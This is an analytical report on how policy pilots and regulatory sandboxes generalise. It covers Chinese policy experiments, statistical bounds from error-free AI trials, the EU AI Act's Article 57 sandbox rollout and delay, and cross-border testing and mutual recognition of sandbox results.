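Even a fully reported trial can mislead. In *The Science of Using Science*, Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019) complain that governments often take it on "blind faith" that a study's result will hold for the wider public. Two common reasons it may not are that the trial took place somewhere unusual or that the people running it tried unusually hard. China's policy experiments include many examples of both.

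Since the 1980s, Chinese ministries have regularly tried policies in a few places before deciding whether to extend them nationwide. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 government documents to reconstruct 633 such experiments between 1980 and 2020. Of these, 53.9% became national policy, twice the adoption rate in the American cities, though the sample leaves out local ideas that never won the central government's backing. The figures here are from the 2021 version of the study. The version published in 2025 keeps its three main findings, on the choice of sites, local effort and how the central government interprets the results.

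The national planning commission says that trial sites should be fairly representative of the country, but in 80.7% of the experiments the sites were richer on average than the places left out. Wang and Yang trace nearly half of this bias to political incentives. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment were 22.3% more likely to be promoted, and leaders with more to gain took part in more experiments. Ministries also assigned 28.8% more experiments to a province after someone who had worked there became minister.

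Local leaders then worked to make the trials succeed. During an experiment, local governments spent about 5% more on the relevant policy area, such as agriculture or infrastructure. The increase was larger where the leader had stronger career incentives. When the same policies went national, places that had not taken part in the trial did not spend more.

The central government could have allowed for all this when it judged the results, but Wang and Yang found that it did so only partly. One of their tests uses the money that counties earn by converting farmland for building. Part of that income depends on terrain and national interest rates, which are unrelated to the quality of the policy on trial. If such a windfall doubled a county's land revenue during a trial, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. Chinese ministries therefore reacted to results, including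 the part that came from luck, whereas American cities barely reacted to the size of an effect.

A reform of county finances shows how early trial results can mislead. It let provinces deal directly with counties, bypassing the prefectures between them, and more than 1,100 counties tried it between 2003 and 2013. The early sites were rich and benefited, so anyone who looked only at the first two years could easily have called the reform a success. When the trial reached poorer counties, their economies did worse under the reform. Wang and Yang estimate that the gains and losses from a national rollout would have roughly cancelled out. The trial ended in 2015, and the reform did not go national.

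For the policies that went national, Wang and Yang estimate that the effect on local economic growth was 74% smaller in the rest of the country than at the trial sites. Places that resembled the trial sites gained more than others.

The 74% probably overstates the effect of favourable sites and extra effort. Governments tend to extend the policies that did best in trials, and some of those did well by chance, so the average would have fallen somewhat even with typical sites and ordinary effort. Economic growth is also a crude measure for policies as different as crop insurance and business licensing. Wang and Yang do not claim that China would have done better without experiments, since they did not study what happens when a government skips the trial.

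Tighter central control would not obviously help. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) found that industrial policies imposed from above tended to suit local conditions poorly and did less for industrial growth. They also found that competition between local officials distorted which policies spread, but estimated that China's losses from centralising have considerably outweighed its gains.

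### The pilot paradox

Career incentives are only part of the problem, because well-meaning people also give pilots special treatment, often for good reasons. Van Buuren, Vreugdenhil and colleagues (2018), in *The pilot paradox*, explored the resulting tension in Dutch climate adaptation projects. In a later report by several of the same researchers, van Popering-Verkerk, Vreugdenhil and colleagues (2020), in *Pilots en hun doorwerking*, distinguish a pilot's internal success from its external success. A pilot succeeds internally if it goes as planned, solves the local problem and produces new knowledge. It succeeds externally if other projects or policies take up what it produced. They list five conditions on which the two pull in different directions:

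| Condition | What helps the pilot itself | What helps others take it up |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the organisation | A free space outside normal structures | A place within the organisation |
| People | A coalition of pioneers | Everyone whose cooperation a wider rollout would need |
| Policy | Freedom from existing rules | A fit with existing aims and habits |
| Scope | A small, clearly defined project | Enough complexity to represent the real problem |
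| Resources | Money and staff set aside for it | Practice at finding resources in ordinary budgets |

The 2020 report covers Dordrecht, a Dutch island city where the municipality and the water board tested ways to adapt to climate change. They wanted their pilots to change how both organisations normally worked. Before design work began, they dropped a planned business park as a candidate site because it was politically sensitive. They later passed over several other sites because they expected too little freedom to develop their own project there. These were sensible ways to get pilots started, but they also removed some of the difficulties a wider rollout would face.

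Two of the pilots, one to bring cleaner water into the city and one to redesign a neighbourhood, led to new approaches and partnerships. But Klimaatadaptatie Nederland's *Spatial Adaptation Living Lab in Dordrecht* reports that busy staff struggled to find time to exchange lessons, and that the pilots had trouble influencing the usual funding and decision-making procedures.

The pilot paradox is a useful checklist, but it has less evidence behind it than the American and Chinese findings. The researchers drew the five conditions from earlier literature and then followed one city, in a project they took part in themselves. They did not measure how much each condition matters. The American trials also suggest the conflict isn't inevitable, since a trial that changes a letter the city already sends has a place in the organisation and an ordinary budget from the start.

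Van Popering-Verkerk and colleagues point out that officials sometimes call a project a pilot only to get an exception to the normal rules, with no intention of repeating it. Other pilots exist mainly to win support by showing that an idea can succeed. Their organisers have good reason to choose an easy site, which is fine for a demonstration but makes the results a poor guide to what will happen elsewhere.

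### What 300 uses without an error can prove

Even a representative trial may be too small to reveal rare failures, which often matter most for safety. Suppose a benefits office tries an AI system that drafts replies to claimants. Staff check 300 drafts and find no serious error, such as telling an eligible person that they don't qualify. The system might still make serious errors, but too rarely for any to appear in those 300 drafts.

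If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of 300 drafts in a row without an error is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

At any higher rate, a clean run of 300 would be a fluke that happens less than one time in twenty. An error rate of 1% would mean 10,000 serious errors in a million uses. The real number may be far lower, even zero, but the trial can't rule out 10,000. A handy approximation for the bound is 3 divided by the number of error-free uses:

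| Uses without a serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

The office needs about 30,000 uses without an error to show that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one error occurs, it needs about 47,000 uses. Companies that run driverless cars count their safety records in millions of miles for the same reason.

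A small trial is also poor at distinguishing a good system from a mediocre one. A system that makes a serious error once in 10,000 uses has a 97% chance of completing a 300-use trial without one. A system with ten times that error rate still has a 74% chance. Both would probably pass, but over a million uses the first would make about 100 serious errors and the second about 1,000.

The calculation rests on several assumptions, and a real pilot can easily break them:

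- Later uses resemble the tested ones. In Singapore's pilot, no number of English queries would have exposed the leak that a tester found by writing in Mandarin.
- Errors are independent of one another. If the 300 drafts went to only 30 claimants, and whether a draft goes wrong depends mostly on the claimant's circumstances, the office has in effect tested about 30 cases. The upper bound is then close to 10%.
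- The checkers notice every serious error. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 2%.
- Staff count errors in the drafts before correcting them. If they count only the errors that reached a claimant, they have measured the system and its human checkers together, which says little about how the system would do without them.

The system must also stay the same, which is where AI differs most from a letter about parking fines. Developers change their models often, sometimes without the customer asking. If the benefits office's supplier installs a new model after the trial, the 300 good drafts are evidence about the old one. The new model may well be better on average and still make a mistake that the old one never made, so strictly speaking the office has to start counting again from zero. At 300 cases a month, the office would need more than eight years to reach 30,000, and its supplier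 is unlikely to keep the same model for that long.

The office can reuse some of its work by running the 300 cases from the first trial through every new version. This takes little effort and will catch some faults that an update introduces. But it covers only situations that came up in that trial, and it is much less useful if the developer has used those cases to train or tune the new model. The office could also widen use in stages and keep checking a random sample of drafts at each stage. The evidence then grows with the number of people exposed, as long as the office repeats the checks after each update.

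### How much of this applies to AI trials?

None of the experiments described in this section tested an AI system or a rule for governing one. Direct evidence would require another authority to repeat a trial with the same procedure and report whether the finding held. Opening a similar sandbox without repeating the test would not be enough. The two studies of Britain's financial sandbox don't replicate each other, because both analysed the same firms. Even for ordinary policies, there is little research. DellaVigna and colleagues knew of no other paper that had compared the size of a trial's effect with other reasons for adopting a policy.

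The finding about routines probably carries over well to AI, because it concerns how public offices work rather than what they were testing. A regulator that adds a question about AI to an inspection form it already uses is changing an existing routine. A sandbox with its own staff, application process and temporary funding is more like a new letter, and it may well lapse unless someone makes it a regular task, however good its results. The figures of 67% and 12% don't carry over, because AI rules differ from utility bills in ways that affect adoption. They can be expensive and meet organised opposition, which would lower it, but they also get far more attention from political leaders, which could raise it.

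The Chinese findings on favourable sites and extra effort seem at least as relevant. Sandbox firms are also selected, and their case officers give them help that no agency could offer a whole industry. A good result under those conditions should therefore be treated as weaker evidence of what would happen elsewhere. It is unknown how much weaker, and the 74% figure from Chinese economic policy shouldn't be used as an estimate.

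The studies of nudges and Chinese reforms measured average effects, and an unusual sample is a serious flaw in that kind of study. A safety trial is often meant to find faults, and a fault is real even if the sample was tiny and the site untypical. One leaked document proves that a system can leak, but 300 uses without a leak still leave considerable doubt about whether it will. A regulator that reads about another country's trial can therefore take the faults seriously straight away and check whether the current version still has them. It has much less reason to rely on clean results without running its own tests.

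## Why has a legal duty been slow to produce AI sandboxes in the EU?

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, required EU member states to open AI sandboxes by 2 August 2026. In May 2026 only one of the 27 had a sandbox running, and in July the EU moved the deadline to August 2027. Before a government can open a sandbox, it needs an authority to run it, a law and skilled staff, and many lacked at least one of these. The European Commission was also late, adopting the common rules for sandboxes on 10 November 2026, three months after the original deadline.

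### What Article 57 requires

Article 57 of the AI Act requires each member state to have at least one national AI sandbox in operation. A government can run one alone, set one up with other states, or join an existing one that covers its companies equally well. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* has the amended text.

The authority running a sandbox agrees a written plan with each company, advises it on the rules and supervises the test, which may take place in real-world conditions. It can stop a test if a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights can't be reduced. The data protection authority must take part if the system handles personal data, as must any other regulator whose field covers the system. The sandbox authority also reports every year to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, and to the AI Board, on which all member states sit.

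Companies choose whether to apply to a sandbox. Genicot (2024), in *From Blueprint to Reality*, expects most applicants to be makers of *high-risk* systems, such as software that filters job applications. The AI Act allows these systems only under strict requirements because they could endanger people's health, safety or rights. Genicot also questions the value of the promised protection from fines, since a system in a sandbox isn't on the market yet and most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply only once it is.

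Article 57 puts little pressure on governments that are slow to open a sandbox. It requires "sufficient resources" but specifies no budget or staff numbers, and it sets no minimum number of participants and no penalty for missing the deadline. The first annual report is due a year after a sandbox opens, so a government that has not opened one does not have to file a report.

### Spain's head start

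Spain began before the duty existed. In October 2022 its government and the Commission launched a joint pilot to prepare for the proposed AI Act, according to digital-magazin.de's *Regulatory Sandbox*, a German trade article. A royal decree gave the sandbox a legal basis in 2023.

Spain opened its first call for applications in late December 2024 and closed it on 30 January 2025. It received 44 applications and accepted 12. Testing began on 3 April, about two and a half years after the launch of the pilot. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) reports that the organisers chose a varied group to learn about as many sectors as possible. The 12 systems included a credit-rating tool, a facial recognition system, software that checks job applications, an early warning system for incidents in crowds and an automated telephone service that monitors patients.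 Spain's data protection agency and its regulator for medicines and medical devices took part.

In December 2025 AESIA, the Spanish AI supervision agency, drew on this experience to publish guidance on complying with the AI Act. Spain had rejected nearly three-quarters of the applications to the sandbox, but the guidance can help companies that never entered it.

It is less clear what other governments learned from Spain's pilot. digital-magazin.de concludes that the experience has hardly reached them, citing the low number of sandboxes elsewhere. That number is weak evidence, because a government can study the pilot closely and still lack a law that allows it to open a sandbox.

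The guidance's late release also limited what others could learn from it, as it appeared only eight months before the original deadline. A government that waited for it would have had to pass a law, hire staff and recruit companies in that time, while Spain took well over a year to get from its decree to its first test. The guidance is also mainly about how AI systems can comply with the Act, which is only part of what a regulator needs to know to run a sandbox.

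Some lessons may have reached other states through the Commission, which worked on the pilot with Spain and later wrote the common rules. But governments that expected common rules had a reason to wait. Ahern notes that early movers might have to undo some of their choices once the rules arrived, and that this is why some called their schemes pilots.

### How far had the other states got?

Most figures on national progress come from Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, who gathered public information on the member states' preparations as of June 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service summarises the results as one sandbox running, five in preparation, four announced and sixteen without published plans. These add up to 26 states rather than 27. The original has the same gap, because Ahern's lists of countries leave out Greece:

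| Stage in June 2025 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Running (1) | Spain |
| In active preparation (5) | Croatia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland |
| Intention announced (4) | Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg, Netherlands |
| No detailed public plans (16) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Denmark, Estonia, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Malta, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Not on any list (1) | Greece |

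The survey records what governments had announced, so some of the sixteen states without public plans may have been further along than their announcements showed. Germany is one of the sixteen, although one of its regulators had started a trial run the month before.

Ahern suggests that experience with a financial sandbox helped some governments plan faster, but the evidence is thin. Ahern's list of financial sandboxes shows that eight of the ten states running, preparing or announcing an AI sandbox already had a financial one, as did ten of the sixteen states without plans. Ahern counts only eight of the sixteen, but that leaves out Estonia and Sweden, which are on the list. With either count, the difference could easily be due to chance because there are so few countries.

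Countries that had already run technology sandboxes did not necessarily move quickly either. Malta has had a sandbox for testing technology since 2022, and the French and Danish data protection authorities have run sandboxes that dealt with AI. As of June 2025, none of the three countries had published detailed plans for a sandbox under the AI Act.

Later counts add little new evidence. The Regulatory Review still counted only one running sandbox in May 2026, but it gave no breakdown by country and may have repeated the 2025 figure. In July, Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) argued that the sandboxes exist in law but not in practice, though its main evidence was Ahern's survey, by then a year old.

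The number at the end of 2026 could be higher than one. Finland had expected its sandbox rules to be in force by February. In Czechia, the head of the national standards agency promised a launch in August, according to Lupa.cz's *V Česku bude možné už letos testovat umělou inteligenci bez hrozby pokut*. Computertrends' *Ovlivněte podobu regulatorního AI sandboxu v Česku* reports that the agency also surveyed companies on whether they would like to join a first pilot group, so it had not yet chosen any participants at that point. Spain's intake of 12 systems is still the only well-documented one.

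### What does a government need to run one?

A sandbox first needs an authority in charge of it, and the AI Act lets each state choose which one. Genicot thinks *market surveillance authorities*, which monitor products already on sale, look best suited because they have to judge whether AI systems comply anyway. Some states were slow to set up any authority. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the deadlines, cites these delays as one reason to put off the rules for high-risk systems.

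The authority then needs legal powers, which usually means waiting for parliament. Latvia passed an enabling law in 2025, but Croatia, Finland and Poland were still drafting theirs in the middle of that year. More legislation may have to follow. Under the AI Act, a company that follows official guidance in good faith will not be fined under that act, or under other laws if the regulators responsible for them helped supervise the test. Genicot doubts that the AI Act can always restrict those regulators' powers, and recommends that governments amend the other laws too.

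Many authorities will be designing a sandbox for the first time, and their staff need to understand both the law and the technology. CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), which collects the views of researchers, officials and lawyers, adds that staff need enough time and independence to investigate each project properly. One proposal is for colleagues to review each other's work to limit individual bias.

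Funding is a particular problem because small companies normally enter free of charge, so the authority covers most of the cost. Many financial regulators had underestimated the resources their sandboxes would need. The AI Act requires authorities to "keep up with the demand" for places, but the Commission's common rules let them consider their own resources when deciding how many applicants to accept. A government could therefore probably meet its duty with a small budget and a handful of participants. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026) reproduces the reasoning behind the Commission's rules.

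Some companies also need computing power, test data or a physical place to try out a product. Genicot reviewed AI sandboxes that data protection authorities had set up before the AI Act and found that none provided technical infrastructure. The EU already funds separate testing centres, and a sandbox can send companies to them. Genicot warns that close links between the two could create conflicts of interest, since the regulator must judge a system that the centre is helping to improve. The proposed solution is a single entry point with separate channels for legal advice and technical help.

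Finally, the regulators have to work together. An AI system that advises patients may fall under the AI Act, data protection law and medical device law. Several contributors to the CybeRights Center note want one authority to lead and to set up a network of contacts at the other regulators before the first company arrives. Otherwise, different offices could give a company contradictory advice.

### Spain, Germany and Ireland

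Spain had most of these elements. AESIA supervises AI and has its own sandbox, and the legal basis and partner regulators were in place before testing began. Sandbox places were in shortest supply. Spain accepted only 12 systems, though it's unclear whether it couldn't supervise more or wanted a small pilot.

In May 2025, Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms and other networks, began simulating a sandbox with the digital ministry of the state of Hesse and the federal data protection commissioner. The partners worked through two medical AI cases and published their final report in March 2026, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes*. They also produced a document on what the AI Act requires of medical devices that use AI.

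The simulation let the German authorities practise working together before any company depended on them. One contributor to the CybeRights Center note praises a national pilot by telecoms, data protection and innovation authorities, very likely this one, for revealing where laws overlap or conflict. But a simulation doesn't fulfil the duty under Article 57, so when the report came out, Germany still had to set up the real sandbox, although it had tested the procedure and produced guidance companies could use.

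Ireland has spread enforcement of the AI Act across 15 authorities, according to *EU AI Act Sandbox Delay and SME Exemptions* (2026), a commentary by the technology firm FoxxeLabs. Regulators who know a sector therefore deal with the AI used in it, but a sandbox often needs several regulators at once. In early 2026, the law and the central office that would bring them together were still only plans. The government published an outline of its AI bill that year and planned to open the office by 2 August, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU Council Strengthens AI Act with New Prohibitions*.

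Czechia had chosen a sandbox operator, and the industry ministry was to pay for start-ups to take part. But the telecoms regulator, one of several authorities that oversee AI there, was still looking for someone to lead its AI team, Lupa.cz reports.

These cases can't show that a single agency is the fastest arrangement. Spain also started earlier than the others and had the Commission's help.

### Was the postponement realistic or too lenient?

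The Commission proposed a package of changes to the AI Act in November 2025. Governments initially wanted to move the sandbox deadline to late 2027, according to Hyperight's *EU AI Act Update*. They later agreed with the Parliament to move it to 2 August 2027. The Parliament approved the package in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as recorded in the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The changes took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

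The lawmakers said they delayed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were late, but they gave no separate reason for the new sandbox date. Pala (2026), reporting for the Anadolu news agency, writes that the new date gives national authorities more time.

There is a good case that member states needed the extra time. Without the common rules, each state would have had to design its own procedure and perhaps rebuild it a few months later. The old timetable also made little sense for companies, because sandboxes were due on the same day as many of the high-risk rules, so a company could have had to comply before it could test. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, four months after the sandbox deadline, and those for AI built into products apply from August 2028.

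Four months is still tight. Spain took about three and a half months to get from its call for applications to its first test. A state that opened its call on 2 August 2027 and worked at the same pace would start testing in mid-November, about two weeks before the first high-risk rules apply. Companies with stand-alone systems would gain very little from a sandbox that opened that late.

The case against the postponement is that it rewarded governments that had done little. About fourteen months before the old deadline, sixteen of them had published no detailed plans. Governments often act only when a deadline is close, so the EU may have removed the pressure just before it would have worked. The lack of plans could also mean that the deadline was ineffective and that moving it did no harm. Ahern had accepted in 2025 that a postponement would give states more time, but warned that putting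 off planning would be a mistake.

The delay may also reduce demand for sandboxes. A company that has until December 2027 to comply has less reason to enter one in 2026, and low demand would give a hesitant government another excuse to wait.

On balance, the new date was reasonable, mainly because the Commission's own rules were so late. But lawmakers set no interim steps. They could have required each state to name its sandbox authority and publish a budget by an earlier date, which would have shown by early 2027 which states were on track. Without such steps, a government with no plans can use the extra year to prepare or let it pass without doing anything.

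### Could small states share a sandbox?

Article 57 allows states to meet their duty jointly, and the Commission encourages this to save resources. But in mid-2025 Ahern found no sign that any state was pursuing a joint AI sandbox, and few encouraging precedents in finance. On 4 December 2026 EU governments agreed a recommendation that supports cross-border sandboxes in all fields, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*.

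Sharing a sandbox would help most with staff and equipment. Three small countries could employ one team of engineers and pay for one set of test facilities. But each would still need its own legal basis, and its data protection authority and sector regulators would have to be involved when a test fell within their remit. The countries would therefore have more authorities to coordinate, which is already difficult within a single state.

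Joining an existing sandbox might be simpler, because the host has already worked out the procedure. But the host would need spare places, and Spain had room for only 12 of the 44 projects in its first call. A small state would probably have to contribute money or staff to get a fair share of the places.

The EU also funds shared support through its EUSAiR project, which offered companies pilots between October 2025 and June 2026. It had room for up to 90 cases, more than seven times Spain's intake. These pilots could give companies and officials some practice, but they don't replace a national sandbox. The AI Office may now open an EU-level sandbox, which the law firm CMS expected to start in 2028. That wouldn't replace national sandboxes either, because it would cover only systems that the AI Office supervises, such as certain products whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose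 model. A small company with a hiring tool or a medical device would normally still depend on its national authorities.

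## Can a test done in one country count in another?

At present, a test done in one country rarely counts in another. A company that has tested a product under one regulator's supervision usually has to start again with the next. Financial regulators tried seriously to change this, but their effort ended with two live tests, only one of which crossed a national border. The EU's new rules for AI sandboxes aim at *mutual recognition*, under which one authority accepts the results of another's tests. The rules make a foreign result easier to use, but an assessor who doubts it can still ask for a new test.

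### The trial that produced two tests

The Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN) is a group of financial regulators that Britain's FCA chairs. It began in January 2019 with a plan for a "global sandbox", in which a firm could test one product in several countries. That year 17 regulators ran a pilot, received 44 applications and chose eight firms to draw up test plans. GFIN's *Cross-Border Testing* (2020) reports that none of the eight began a test. Some products weren't ready, and some firms couldn't find the regulated partner they needed in each country.

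Applying to the pilot was also tedious. Every regulator had its own form, so the average firm filled in four to six. For the next round, GFIN introduced a single online form, a guide to what each regulator offered and a joint test plan. It also gave each firm a lead regulator as its only point of contact.

Twenty-three regulators took part in that round, which opened in October 2020. According to GFIN's *The Global Financial Innovation Network Cross-Border Testing Initiative* (2022), they received 38 applications, accepted nine firms and saw two through to a live test. The other seven withdrew or failed to agree a test plan with the regulators. (GFIN's own count is six, which doesn't add up.)

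One of the two was Bedrock AI, a Canadian company whose software searches company filings for signs of misconduct or crisis. Four regulators tested it, all of them Canadian, because Canada regulates securities by province. The test that crossed borders involved a Polish company, Business Reporting – Advisory Group, which was developing a template for sustainability reports. The Bank of Lithuania led that test, with regulators from Bahrain, Bermuda, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

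Both products were meant to help regulators do their own work. Many of the countries don't require a licence for software of this kind, which made cross-border testing easier. We can therefore learn little from the trial about the harder case of a loan or investment sold to the public under several sets of rules at once.

Allen notes that no later cohort followed and sees this as a reason for pessimism about cross-border sandboxes. The pandemic caused some of the delays, since regulators and firms couldn't meet in person. But the work was also heavy for the lead regulators, who had to chase answers across time zones and lent staff to tests that lacked IT experts and data analysts.

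Meanwhile, the network grew from 12 founding members to more than 70, according to the FCA's *Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN)*. It also found lighter ways to cooperate, such as events that don't require a regulator to let anyone into its market. The FCA's *GFIN Greenwashing TechSprint* describes one in 2023, in which 15 regulators and 13 firms spent three months building tools to detect exaggerated environmental claims.

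### Why separate admission rules multiply

The single form saved firms a lot of repeated paperwork, but each regulator still judged applications by its own admission rules, and only some accepted firms without a licence. GFIN had said from the start that it would not try to harmonise these rules.

An invented example shows how quickly separate rules add up. Suppose four regulators each accept 60% of applicants and decide independently. The share of firms that all four accept is

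0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13, or about 13%.

No single regulator is especially strict, but only about one firm in eight is accepted by all of them. With twelve regulators, that share falls to about 0.2%. Some firms in the GFIN round applied to more than a dozen.

Real regulators don't decide independently, because they look for many of the same qualities and a well-prepared firm is likely to impress all of them. The real share should therefore be higher than 13%, and would be 60% if the four always agreed. It could also be lower than 13% if meeting one regulator's rules made it harder to meet another's. GFIN accepted 24% of applications, but without each regulator's own acceptance rate we can't tell how many of the rejections came from involving several regulators.

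The number of firms that get through also depends on how the network combines the regulators' verdicts. GFIN describes its rule in two ways. In one passage a firm had to satisfy every regulator it had applied to, and in another it had to satisfy at least two. If two acceptances out of four are enough, 82% of the firms in the example get through, compared with 13% if all four are required. A network could therefore have many more tests without any regulator lowering its standards, by letting each firm test in any country whose regulator accepts it.

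### What authorities can share

GFIN's regulators shared paperwork. Authorities can also share test methods, results or the legal decision itself, and each of these saves more work than the last. Imagine a company that has tested software for spotting skin cancer in Spain and now wants to sell it in Finland:

| What the two countries share | What the company saves | What the Finnish authority saves | What the Finnish authority can still do |
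|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | Rewriting its application and test plan | Finding its way around an unfamiliar document | Ask for a different test |
| Test methods | Designing a second test | Working out whether the Spanish method was sound | Run the same test again |
| Results, through mutual recognition | Repeating the test | The staff and equipment for a test | Draw a different legal conclusion from the results |
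| The legal decision | A second approval procedure | The whole assessment | Act later if the product proves unsafe |

Sharing more also requires more trust, because the Finnish authority has fewer chances to catch a Spanish mistake. Mutual recognition is hard to justify without common test methods, because the Finnish authority would have to rely on a test it might have designed quite differently.

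Even if the Finnish authority fully trusts the Spanish test, the result may not hold in Finland, where patients have paler skin on average and clinics may use other cameras. The authority could reasonably ask for a small extra test on local photographs.

In the EU, a high-risk AI system has to pass a *conformity assessment*, a check against the AI Act's requirements, before a company can sell it. One assessment covers all 27 member states. A sandbox test comes earlier, so its value in other countries depends largely on how much of it counts toward that assessment.

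### What the EU's common rules cover

The European Commission adopted Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487 on 10 November 2026. It applies to every sandbox under the AI Act. The aims set out in its recitals, the opening section that explains its purpose, include mutual recognition of results. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) reproduces the recitals.

The recitals are most detailed about admission. Authorities are to consider whether a project faces a real regulatory or practical difficulty, how much others could learn from it and whether it serves the public interest. They also weigh how mature the proposal is and how innovative the system is. They can add their own criteria if they can justify them.

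The AI Board provides templates, and an authority may depart from one only if a project strictly needs it. The rule was weaker in the European Commission's December 2025 draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), which only required authorities to take the templates into account.

The draft also made "economic viability" a criterion. The EDPS, the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, objected that authorities might find this impossible to judge and that the AI Act doesn't mention it. The final recitals mention maturity but not viability.

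Authorities can still reach different decisions under common criteria, because officials may disagree about whether an idea is innovative, or a sandbox may be full. This matters less than it did for GFIN's firms, because the AI Act is the same law in every member state. If authorities elsewhere take the result seriously, a company needs only one sandbox to accept it, so its chances no longer depend on several authorities all saying yes.

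Two documents record that result. Under the draft, the *written proof* lists what the company completed and which legal requirements the authority examined. The *exit report* adds the legal problems that came up, how the participants solved them, any serious incidents, and tests or tools that others could reuse. The draft gave the authority two months to deliver the report to the company.

However, other countries may never see the report. Under the text in Prighter's *Chapter 6*, the Commission and the AI Board can read it only if the company agrees, and publication needs the explicit consent of both the company and the authority. The draft let authorities publish non-confidential key findings, but the EDPS found it unclear how this fitted with the company's right to refuse publication of the full report.

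Companies with poor results have the most reason to refuse, so the published reports will probably give too favourable a picture, as journals do when they publish only successful trials.

Language is another obstacle. An authority can publish in any of the EU's official languages, so a report in Hungarian would satisfy the rules even if few assessors elsewhere could read it. The recitals, in Europalov's text, encourage authorities to include a widely understood language but don't require it.

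### Why leaving a sandbox is not a pass

A *presumption of conformity* is a legal rule that treats a product as compliant unless someone shows that it isn't. Under the AI Act, a company can gain this presumption by following official European standards, but not by completing a sandbox. According to the recitals, leaving a sandbox also doesn't count as approval to put the system on the market.

The recitals give no reason for this, but there are good ones. A sandbox project may cover only some of the Act's requirements, and the company may change the system before launch. The authority has also spent months advising the company, so a presumption would in effect let it approve its own advice. It would also require authorities in the other 26 states to start from that authority's verdict.

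The report has some legal weight. Market surveillance authorities and *notified bodies*, the independent organisations that assess certain products before sale, must take it "positively into account" and use it to speed up the conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent".

The wording leaves assessors a lot of discretion. One who finds a well-documented accuracy test in the exit report might check only what has changed since. A more sceptical assessor might give the report some credit but repeat the test anyway, and the company would struggle to show that this broke the rule.

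The benefit also depends on the product. The maker of a hiring tool normally carries out the conformity assessment itself, so there is no outside procedure for the exit report to shorten, though the report may help if an inspector asks questions later. A high-risk medical device has to go through a notified body, and if the report saves several months there, that could be reason enough to join a sandbox.

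### Is it worth a company's while?

Ahern names attracting companies as one of the three main challenges for AI sandboxes, along with capacity and coordination. Small companies normally get the official advice and the protection from fines for free, while larger ones may have to pay the authority's costs for their participation. Companies from outside the EU must pay and appoint a representative who takes responsibility for them, according to newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek press report.

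In return, a company gives up staff time and lets a regulator look closely at an unfinished product. Under the draft rules, the sandbox authority also had to give market surveillance authorities more information about the system if they asked for it during a later inspection. That is good for safety, because regulators should still be able to find out about a known weakness after the test ends, but it could also make a company less willing to reveal one.

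Investors may provide another incentive, because they might treat admission as a sign of quality whatever the law says about approval, as they may have done with the British financial sandbox. A start-up could then benefit as soon as it is admitted, long before anyone writes an exit report.

The companies with most to gain are probably those whose legal position is unclear and whose product needs an outside assessment. A company that already knows how the rules apply to it has little reason to spend months in a sandbox. According to the recitals, sandboxes should concentrate on cases of legal uncertainty, so a low number of applicants wouldn't prove that a sandbox had failed.

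A presumption of conformity would attract more companies. It would also make it much more tempting to look for an easy sandbox.

### Would companies choose the most lenient sandbox?

*Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes' ecosystem* (Longo, Bagni and Seferi, 2025) warns of *forum shopping*, in which companies pick the country whose regime suits them best. A national sandbox can't set the AI Act aside, so the differences between countries would be subtler. An authority might agree to an undemanding test plan, read an unclear rule generously or write a flattering exit report. It might be tempted to do so if its government wanted to show off a busy sandbox.

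There is hardly any evidence yet on whether companies seek out lenient regulators, because they have had almost no AI sandboxes to choose between. GFIN's trial gives a weak hint that leniency isn't what attracts them most. Its 38 applicants most often chose the regulators of Britain, Singapore, Hong Kong, Abu Dhabi and Dubai, all established financial centres. But the firms could apply to as many regulators as they liked, so they didn't have to choose between strict and lenient ones.

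The EU's common rules leave authorities less room to be lenient. Authorities use the same criteria and templates and must tell the AI Office when they suspend a project. The Commission and the AI Board are also to evaluate the sandboxes, possibly with help from an independent body.

But a template can't ensure that two authorities test equally hard. Two exit reports might both record that a system passed an accuracy check, even though one authority used 10,000 cases from five hospitals and the other used 200 that the company supplied. An assessor in a third country needs those details to know how far to trust either report.

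Shared test methods would help most here, but they are less developed than the forms. *The Sandbox Configurator* (2025) proposes one starting point, a framework to support technical assessment in AI sandboxes. The Commission's draft would also have required authorities to publish testing tools and benchmarks from their sandboxes once these proved relevant to compliance.

Longo and colleagues prefer joint sandboxes. Countries that run one together can't undercut each other, and companies would face a handful of schemes instead of nearly 30. The partner countries would have to divide the places fairly, by fixed quotas or in proportion to each country's applications. Joint sandboxes would reduce undercutting but not end it, since they could still compete with one another.

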